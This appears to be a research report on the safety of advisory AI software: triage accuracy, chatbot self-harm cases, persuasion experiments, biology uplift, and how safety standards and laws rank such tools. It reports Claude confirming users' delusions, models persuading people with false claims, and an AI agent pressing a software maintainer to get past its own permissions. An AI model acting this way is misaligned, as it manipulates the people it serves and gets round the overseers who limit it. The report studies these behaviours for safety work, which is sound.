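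Other tests give lower rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 4.7 per cent of ChatGPT-5.5's responses to questions about breathing problems, 9.3 per cent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 13.3 per cent of Grok 4.1's. On the high-risk questions, where a delay would do the most harm, the rates were 8, 16 and 22 per cent.

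*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates between 2 and 17.2 per cent in earlier studies, and no serious injury that any study attributed to the software. The studies were too small for this to be strong evidence of safety. The study with the highest under-triage rate covered 877 assessments. Even if its researchers had followed up every patient and found no serious injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as about one in 290, because the usual upper limit after seeing no events is 3 divided by the number of cases. At that rate, a service with a million users a week could seriously injure thousands of people a week.

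Too much caution also causes harm, because each unnecessary visit to a doctor takes an appointment from somebody else. ChatGPT Health told 64.8 per cent of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it never sent them to an emergency department. In one of the reviewed studies, 60 per cent of the users who got needlessly urgent advice intended to follow it.

### Self-harm and delusion

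Some people who use software that advises the public will be in crisis, and a company can try to make the software detect this. ChatGPT Health shows a banner with the number of a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that for one suicidal patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his thoughts and feelings. When they added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger, it appeared in none. It appeared in four of 14 further written cases. The banner should be more reliable for patients who have thought of a method, but it was more reliable for a patient who had not.

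*Large language models for late-life depression* tested chatbots with questions about depression in old age. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases that called for one, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. An incomplete response may still help someone, but a trained crisis-line worker would be expected to do better.

Two American lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to the deaths of teenagers. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of talking to chatbots on the company's Character.AI service. She alleges that the company designed the chatbots to seem human and keep children attached, that they held sexual conversations with him, and that the service did not get him help when he spoke of suicide.

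In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution, and she allowed claims that the app was a defectively designed product. Such a ruling assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the claims could succeed. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. A settlement doesn't establish fault or cause, so the case is unlikely to produce a finding on whether the chatbot led to Setzer's death. Character Technologies had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

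Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. According to their complaint, ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from telling his family, and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor brought in a person.

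On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post, *Helping people when they need it most*, with a general admission that its product's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. In its answer to the lawsuit in November 2025, the company denied causing Adam's death. It said that he had been suicidal for years, that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards. At the end of 2025, no court had ruled on these competing accounts.

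OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals and the Raines' figure of 377 flagged messages can both be right. If they are, the software repeatedly detected the danger but each time warned only the boy himself. A school counsellor with the same information could have called other people. Involving a parent or the police also has drawbacks, since teenagers who expect it may stop confiding in anyone, and false alarms would send strangers to people's homes.

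OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These are counts of people who bring their distress to ChatGPT. Most of them may have been unwell before they opened it, and some will have felt better afterwards. But if ChatGPT's answers made things worse for one in a thousand of the 1.2 million, that would be 1,200 people a week.

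Anthropic has looked for signs of this harm in conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of the first type, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

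In most of the worrying cases, Claude agreed with something the user already believed, such as that relatives or government agents were following them, rather than making up a falsehood. The belief grew more elaborate each time Claude confirmed it, and users often sought that confirmation. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got more approval than average, which is worrying for any developer who trains models on such ratings.

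Sharma and colleagues also searched for evidence that the distortion had happened. They found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had done something they regretted or that went against their values in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote for them, and later said that the words weren't really theirs. Regretting a message is a minor harm, but other users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed.

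These rates probably miss cases, because people harmed after a conversation may never return to report it. They could also be too high, because a model classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a one-level error could turn "moderate" into "severe". There is also no comparison with friends, forums or search results, which can confirm people's delusions too. The study does show that risk varies by topic, with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carrying a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

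### Persuasion

Claude was not trying to change those users' minds, but researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have measured what happens when a model is instructed to do so. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

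| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics and could win up to £1,000. They trained for about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

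The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and 12 under them. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. People may therefore find software's advice harder to judge when it gives more reasons faster.

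In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, though very little money was at stake.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinions or any effect on donations.

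These experiments didn't test whether the software could persuade people to harm others. Moving someone 13 points on a tax policy, or getting them to donate 21 pence for children in need, is very different from persuading a nurse to withhold a drug, because people have little reason to resist a good cause but know they should resist a request to injure someone. The participants were also strangers in a paid study who had agreed to talk for 15 minutes.

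However, some harmful acts need only a short lapse in judgment. A person who transfers their savings to a fraudster can't undo it by changing their mind a week later, so the fading of the effect would do little to protect them. People who oversee software also already follow a large share of its wrong advice, even when it makes no special effort to persuade them. I think these results are good evidence that an AI instructed to argue can win a text argument against the person checking it, but weak evidence about whether it could talk a reluctant person into hurting someone.

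### Users who intend harm

All the arguments for letting software act only through a person assume that the person would rather prevent harm. If the user wants to cause harm, the added risk depends on how much the software adds to what they could already do.

Biological weapons are the most feared case, and a randomised trial has tested part of the worry in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. About half could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

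Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

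The study's other measures suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did at least slightly better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the estimate suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks.

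A null result for those models doesn't limit how much later ones could help, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. It is more useful as evidence of why people failed. Some obstacles were errors by the models, which often gave wrong technical details that a novice couldn't recognise. Better models would avoid many of these errors. Other obstacles were manual, and better text alone would help less with those. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows what to do with your hands. The trial also gave everyone a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it tested beginners, who may not be the users to worry about most.

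Anthropic's statements from 2026 concern that other group. In its June system card (a developer's report on tests of its own models) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The claim of uplift is compatible with the trial, because an expert with a laboratory can spot a model's mistakes and already has the manual skills. However, it is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, and it isn't supported by a randomised trial of experts comparable to Hong's trial of novices.

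### Software that seeks out a person

Unlike in the cases above, software can also approach a person first. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, had pressed the maintainer of a software project, who refused. Maintainers decide which changes go into a program, so an agent that persuades one can achieve an effect that its own permissions don't allow. The refusal shows that a person can stop such an attempt, but a single case can't show how many other maintainers would have refused. An agent can also approach a hundred maintainers with little more effort than it takes to approach one. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of giving in, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent.

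## How do safety standards and laws rank software that only advises?

Most safety standards and laws that cover advisory software rank it by how bad the outcome could be and how much of the decision the software makes. The rank determines how much checking the maker must do. The hospital's infection score is hard to rank because the worst outcome is death, but the software officially decides nothing.

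Engineers normally define risk as severity combined with probability. For software, the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, the safety standard for American military equipment, replaces probability with how much control the software has. It describes the chance that a single software function fails as "difficult at best" to determine, and doesn't allow estimates from historical data. The other schemes mostly follow similar reasoning, which assumes that a person who makes the decision will stop some of the errors.

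### Defence

The ranking starts from a hazard and not from the program, as Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the standard, explains. The same program can therefore rank high for one hazard and low for another. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital, marginal if it could cost someone a day's work, and negligible below that. (There are also criteria for environmental damage and smaller financial losses.)

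The analyst then chooses one of five control categories. Each combination of category and severity gives an index from 1 (the most demanding) to 5.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way to intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must immediately take a set action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
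| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. Index 2 omits the code analysis, index 3 also omits the design analysis, and index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Software isn't banned for ranking high. If a team skips the work for index 1, its manager must record the risk as high and either pay for the work or prepare a case for accepting the risk.

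The infection score does not meet either part of the definition of "influential" software. The category covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for accidents that are marginal or negligible. It also requires that nobody has to act to avoid the accident, but the woman in bed 12 needed a nurse to act. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), a paper by Navy engineers, also puts software that supplies safety-critical information no lower than category 3 when a failure could be catastrophic. However, the matrix still has a box for influential software with catastrophic outcomes, and a contractor in a hurry might use it.

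Category 3 requires several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. The ward meets this requirement for patients whose names are in red, because a nurse looks at them, a doctor examines them and a laboratory tests their blood. Patients with low scores have only the evening round as a safeguard, so category 3 does not fit. The nearest remaining category is 2, which gives index 1.

The code analysis at index 1 is a poor fit for a learning component. Nagy and Sivapragasam mention a method that tests whether each condition in a program's decisions can change the result by itself, and they judge that the full set of tasks would probably be impossible for a learned function. The hospital's program makes only one decision, whether p has reached 20 per cent, so two tests, one above the threshold and one below, would cover it completely, but neither would reveal that the weights fail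 for patients on the woman's blood-pressure drug.

Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore recommend giving such software less control, which moves it to a category with less demanding requirements. This is good advice if the new safeguard works, but it also gives a programme a reason to add a person mainly to qualify for that category.

The Pentagon has amended the standard but doesn't appear to have replaced it. The amendment, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), is dated 27 September 2023. In another talk titled *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) connect the change with a plan to reduce civilian harm. They also report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A new edition, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and a higher council approved. On 1 May 2026, a local safety supplement, the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026),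 still cited 882E with Change 1.

### Medical devices

In a 2014 document, N12, IMDRF proposed a grid that ranks medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's information is for. Category IV is the highest.

| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
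| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Information used to treat or diagnose leads to action immediately or soon. Information used to drive management helps guide the next test or treatment, for instance by detecting early signs of disease. Information used only to inform sets out options or gathers facts, and leads to no action in the near term.

The infection score looks for early signs of a condition that can kill, so it belongs in category III. If nurses had to call the doctor for every red name, there would be a good argument for category IV. But a vendor might try for category II without changing the program or the screen, by describing the product as "informing staff of patients' readings and risk". IMDRF warned in 2025 that otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use are distinct devices. That document supplements N12 and gives no guidance on which class a product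 belongs in.

Rule 11 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies advisory software by the harm that could result from the decisions it informs. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. For class IIa and above, an outside body must assess the maker's work.

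The wording of Rule 11 doesn't take into account how much of the decision the software makes. Read literally, it puts the infection score in class III, because a nurse's decision to leave a patient until evening can kill. But official EU guidance combines the rule with IMDRF's grid, and puts software that drives management in a critical condition in class IIb. Software that only informs is still at least class IIa. The guidance therefore lowers the class somewhat because a person makes the decision, but never enough to avoid an outside assessment. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes that would move some software to lower classes.

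### The American test of independent review

American law draws a sharper boundary, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some advisory software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must meet four conditions, and the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The software must not process medical images, or signals and patterns from devices that measure the body. It must work with medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must support or make recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that person independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

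The infection score is a device under this guidance. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a professional, and software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs that a patient is getting worse. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice.

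Urgency alone can change how the FDA treats a program. The FDA describes software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against that software. If the software predicted the risk for the next 24 hours, the rules would apply.

For software that advises on less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends telling the health professional in plain language what inputs the software needs, how its makers developed and tested it, and what data they used. The output should also point out missing or unexpected values. In one of the FDA's examples, software that learned from 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision isn't urgent, but the software still counts as a device because the doctor can't find out which inputs it considers, how independent the test cases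 were, or which factors shaped the recommendation.

Full disclosure would help a careful doctor, but it might not have helped the woman in bed 12. The software didn't expect her drug as an input, so it had no missing value to report. The nurse would have had to read the list of inputs, notice that it didn't include drugs, and know that her drug slows the heart.

The test depends on what the maker intends and what the professional could review, not on how often professionals catch wrong recommendations. The FDA says only that developers "may need" to test usability in some cases. It limits urgent software partly on the grounds that automation bias increases when there isn't enough time to consider other information. That sounds right, although in the two experiments described earlier, time pressure did not measurably increase how often people followed wrong advice. Software can easily meet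 that limit and still have users who don't check its recommendations.

The FDA published a version of its latest guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA issued the first version without public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary of the first version by the law firm Covington, says that the FDA moved its limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth without changing its overall approach. Covington adds that the FDA still hadn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

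Software that makes recommendations to patients can't use the exemption, because the third condition requires the recommendations to go to a health professional. This fits the evidence that members of the public struggle to judge a chatbot's medical advice. The FDA still doesn't review every health app, because other policies spare many low-risk products. Covington notes that the January guidance continued to focus on software for professionals.

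### Aviation and industry

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning sorts systems by what the software does and how much authority the user keeps. At Level 1, the software helps people gather or analyse information (1A) or supports their decisions (1B). At Level 2, people and software share the work, and the software either carries out actions that the user directs (2A) or decides and acts while the user supervises (2B). At Level 3, the software decides and acts with little or no supervision.

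If the aviation levels were applied to a hospital, the infection score would be at Level 1A, because it only analyses information. If the software showed the nurse which bed to visit first, it would be at Level 1B. The user has full authority throughout Level 1, so the rule that the nurse must call the doctor for every red name would not really fit there, even though the software carries out no action.

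EASA assesses a system's level separately from how bad its failure could be, and both affect what the developer must show. A Level 1 system whose mistakes could bring down an aircraft can therefore still need rigorous evidence.

For industrial safety systems, the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts uses of AI into levels by how closely the AI is connected to a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown. Level A covers AI inside the safety system while it runs, and Level B covers AI that engineers use to develop the system. The AI can make automated decisions in sublevels A1 and B1, but not in A2 and B2. At Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by making emergencies more frequent. At Level D, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function well enough that it has no effect on it.

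Software that advises a plant operator would often be at Level C. Suppose learned software recommends running a reactor hotter, the operator agrees, and the emergency shutdown is then needed ten times a year instead of once. The shutdown still fails once in 1,000 attempts, but expected failures rise from one in 1,000 years to one in 100, even though the software never touched the safety system. A maker who called the software "only advice" and put it at Level D would miss this added risk.

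TR 5469 describes methods and properties but sets no binding requirements. ISO and its sister organisation, the IEC, have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to contain requirements.

### The EU's AI Act

Most of the schemes described so far deal with injury and damage. Under MIL-STD-882E, Angela Lipps's months in jail would not count as an accident. The EU's AI Act also covers fundamental rights, so it applies to software that can lead to people losing their liberty or livelihood.

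Software can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by certain other EU laws and must undergo outside assessment under them. The infection score would qualify because it is a medical device in class IIa or above. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, hiring, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, emergency triage, or several kinds of police work. Much of the software with these uses only ranks or scores people, and someone else makes the decision.

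Article 6(3) exempts some of this software if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the software must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing a proper human review, or prepare for an assessment. Software that profiles people never qualifies. The exemption also covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so the maker of the infection score couldn't use it.

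A program that sorts benefit applications by postcode would probably be exempt, but the Dutch fraud model would not be, even if an official made every final decision, because it scored people on their personal characteristics. A program that summarises each application is harder to classify. It does preparatory work, but an officer with 2.4 minutes per file may read only the summary. If the summary leaves out a medical certificate, the program has greatly influenced the outcome. The provider is the first to judge whether the exemption applies, usually before it knows how busy the officers will be.

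Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations. But awareness is weak protection, since doctors with 20 hours of training on language models still did worse when the advice was wrong.

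For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can exempt the police from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate. Even when the requirement applies, the second officer adds little because both officers compare the same two faces and have no other evidence to check the match against.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, medical device law still applies to the hospital, and data protection law still applies to the benefits office.

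### One score under seven schemes

The table compares the ordinary ward, where the nurse is free to decide, with a ward where she must call the doctor for every red name. The military, aviation and industrial schemes don't cover hospitals, so those entries are analogies.

| Scheme | Nurse decides | Nurse must call for every red name |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Category 3 for red names, nearer 2 for low scores | Category 2, index 1 |
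| IMDRF N12 | Category III | Arguably IV |
| EU Rule 11 | IIb under the guidance, III read literally | Arguably III |
| FDA | Medical device | Medical device |
| EASA | Level 1A | Doesn't fit Level 1 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Level C | Closer to A1 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |

The medical rules and the AI Act would all place the score under device-level or high-risk regulation, even when the nurse is free to decide. Only EASA's level looks low, and it leaves out severity. So these schemes give little reason to think that software without actuators needs no safety work.

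The hospital can move from the left column to the less reassuring right-hand one by sending staff a single memo, which the vendor may never see. The same move happens without a memo if nurses start following every score. A rank assigned before the sale is therefore based on how someone expected the ward to work.

### Does a human decision lower the risk?

Ranking software lower because a person makes the final decision relies on an assumption about how often people accept wrong advice. In the experiments described earlier, people followed wrong advice in roughly 10 to 80 per cent of cases. At 10 per cent, the person removes nine-tenths of the risk from wrong outputs, and at 80 per cent only a fifth. IMDRF's grid ranks software for critical conditions two categories lower if it informs a decision than if it treats or diagnoses, regardless of how often users accept wrong advice.

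A lighter rank can also use up the protection that a person provides. In the first worked example, the staff halved the harm from wrong scores, from two patients in 1,000 to one. Suppose the maker does less testing because a nurse decides, and the software is then wrong for two patients in 100 instead of one:

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.002

That is two in 1,000 again, so patients are no safer than they would be with better-tested software that decided by itself.

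MIL-STD-882E treats human action as a weaker safeguard when it ranks remedies than when it ranks software. Its preferred remedy is to design the hazard out. Warning devices rank near the bottom, and procedures and training rank last. For catastrophic or critical hazards, it recommends against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. An instruction in a hospital manual that nurses should use their own judgement is one such procedure.

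Ben Green makes the fullest case against oversight requirements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Of the 41 policies he surveyed, some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects that the evidence suggests people can't do the job these policies give them. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty or contentious software look legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

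EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied scores to lenders, who made the final decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the restriction can apply even when a person approves the final decision. But someone still has to show how strongly an organization relied on a score, and police forces and benefits offices often lack the records needed to do so.

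Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the software only after approval. This would have forced the Home Office to test its confidence in trained officers before relying on it.

Green's first objection is strongest when people see only the software's output, and weaker when they have good independent evidence. Most dermatologists who were right at first kept their answer when CORA was wrong, and the school security team near Baltimore correctly cancelled the false gun alert. Green's evidence also doesn't show that removing the person would be safer, and he doesn't propose removing people wherever oversight is imperfect. A person can hear an appeal or notice something the form has no field for. His remedy would also be hard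 for some organizations to carry out. A small council that wants software to sort its housing applications may have nobody who can run a trial, and could keep a worse manual process instead.

According to Gonzalez and Newberger, Commissioner Makary presented the FDA's January documents as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". There is a reasonable safety argument for lighter rules. Much of the software that the FDA leaves alone warns of drug interactions, finds the relevant guideline or reminds a doctor that a screening test is due. A doctor could look up the same information in a book, but would sometimes forget to. Reviewing all of this software would delay useful products and take reviewers away from software that reads scans.

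A regulator can't tell from a rank based only on the product whether delaying or releasing it would be the mistake. In the two invented hospitals described earlier, the same software prevented 2.6 serious harms a year in one and added 5.4 in the other. Holding it back for a year from 100 hospitals of the first kind would leave 260 serious harms unprevented, and releasing it to 100 of the second kind would cause 540 in a year.

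That is an argument for putting some duties on the hospital as well as the vendor. The AI Act partly does this. From August 2028, the hospital would have to assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee the score. It would also have to monitor how the software performs. The Act does not require the hospital to measure how many wrong scores those people catch.

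## How can the safety of such a system be assessed?

Whatever rank the infection score gets, the hospital still needs a way to find out whether its wards are safe when staff use it. Testing the software alone won't show that. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) repeats Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A score could be right for 99 patients in 100 and still lead to the death of the hundredth, while a much less accurate score might harm nobody on a ward where nurses examined every patient anyway.

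### From losses to requirements

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, works backwards from the harm. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control loops, and looks first for unsafe actions in them and then for the causes of those actions.

Someone first has to decide what counts as the system. Dobbe advises including the conditions that contribute to accidents and that the designers have some control over. For the hospital, these include the software, the screen, the colleagues who type in readings, the nurses and doctors, the laboratory, the patients' treatment, and management's rules about red names. The strain of bacteria is excluded because nobody at the hospital chooses it.

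Two losses are enough for this example. A patient dies or suffers serious injury because an illness goes untreated, or because of treatment they didn't need. Three hazards can lead to them:

- Staff believe that an infected patient is at low risk.
- Staff treat an uninfected patient for an infection.
- Staff leave a sicker patient unattended while they deal with a false alarm.

In the control loop, the nurse is the controller and the software supplies feedback. A controller's action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller takes it when they shouldn't, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short. Strictly, the unsafe action on this ward is the nurse's, and the score is one of its causes. With advisory software, though, it is easier to check first whether the advice is unsafe in any of these ways, and then trace how it affects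 what the person does.

| The advice is | Example | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Given, but wrong | An infected patient on a drug that slows her heart scores 6 per cent | The nurse leaves her until the evening |
| Withheld | Nobody has typed in a patient's readings, so there is no score | The nurse takes the blank for a low risk |
| Late | A colleague takes readings at one o'clock and types them in at three | The nurse calls the doctor two hours late |
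| Prolonged | A name stays red after the laboratory has ruled out infection | Staff continue the antibiotic, or learn to ignore red names |

The analyst then writes out each unsafe action in full, for instance "the nurse does not call the doctor when an infected patient scores below 20 per cent, which leads to the first hazard". The "when" clause is essential because not calling the doctor is right for most patients with low scores.

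The last step is to find causes. An infected patient might score low because a thermometer reads low, because a colleague opened the wrong record, or because the patient takes a drug the model doesn't account for. STPA prompts analysts to look for such causes, but finding them takes the right knowledge. A pharmacist might take only a minute to think of drugs that slow the heart, which a team of programmers might never consider.

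Each cause should lead to a requirement that someone can test:

- If a patient takes a drug that slows the heart, the screen says that there is no reliable score.
- The screen shows when staff took the readings, and marks a missing score differently from a low one.
- A clear laboratory result turns a red name back to normal within ten minutes.
- A nurse looks at every patient at least once every four hours, whatever their score.
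- Management does not change what staff must do about red names until someone has redone the analysis.

The four-hourly check could have helped the woman in bed 12 even if nobody had thought of her drug. That makes it more valuable than a requirement aimed at one known fault, but it also takes some of the nursing time the hospital bought the score to save.

### Failure modes and the PHASE method

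Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is an older method, used by engineers since the 1940s. The analyst lists the parts of a system, the ways each part could fail, and the effects of each failure. Many teams also rate each failure for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect. In the hospital, the analyst would readily find a dead thermometer battery, a lost network connection or a crashed server, and could also list "score too low" as a failure of the model. The analyst is less likely to find the memo that makes nurses call the doctor for every red name, because no part fails when management sends it.

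In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to learned software as PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They had earlier compared FMEA with STPA on text-to-image models. They report that STPA gave them a more structured search for sources of harm and also covered hazards from the setting, such as how a company organises its development work. This is modest evidence, because the comparison covered only one kind of software and the researchers later built their own method on STPA.

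PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but counts losses of privacy or justice as well as injuries. The same program can be a controller in one diagram and a source of feedback in another. PHASE also covers what happens when retraining or wider use changes the software's capabilities after safeguards are in place.

One of the three case studies closely resembles the invented ward. Developers at a Dutch hospital are working on a model to warn doctors of late-onset sepsis in premature babies before anyone suspects it. Rismani and colleagues analysed the model's data collection, development and clinical use separately. One hazard in the data was that some readings might exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Epic's older score had the same defect.

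For clinical use, they found twelve unsafe actions involving the software's alarms and the physician's blood culture orders, diagnoses, and prescriptions. They drew one control loop in which physicians were free to ignore the alarm and another in which they had to use it. They argue that even if an audit of the model alone showed acceptable performance, a doctor could still misdiagnose a baby by trusting the alarm too much or misreading it.

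That argument is convincing, but the case studies can't show what share of the real hazards PHASE finds. One lead analyst conducted each study and checked the results with experts and against published work. Doctors weren't yet using the sepsis model, so there were no accidents to compare with the list. For simplicity, the analysis left nurses and parents out of the diagram of clinical use. On the invented ward, the same simplification would leave out the person who makes the decision. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts' choices shape the result, and suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare their lists.

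### Assuming that the score is wrong

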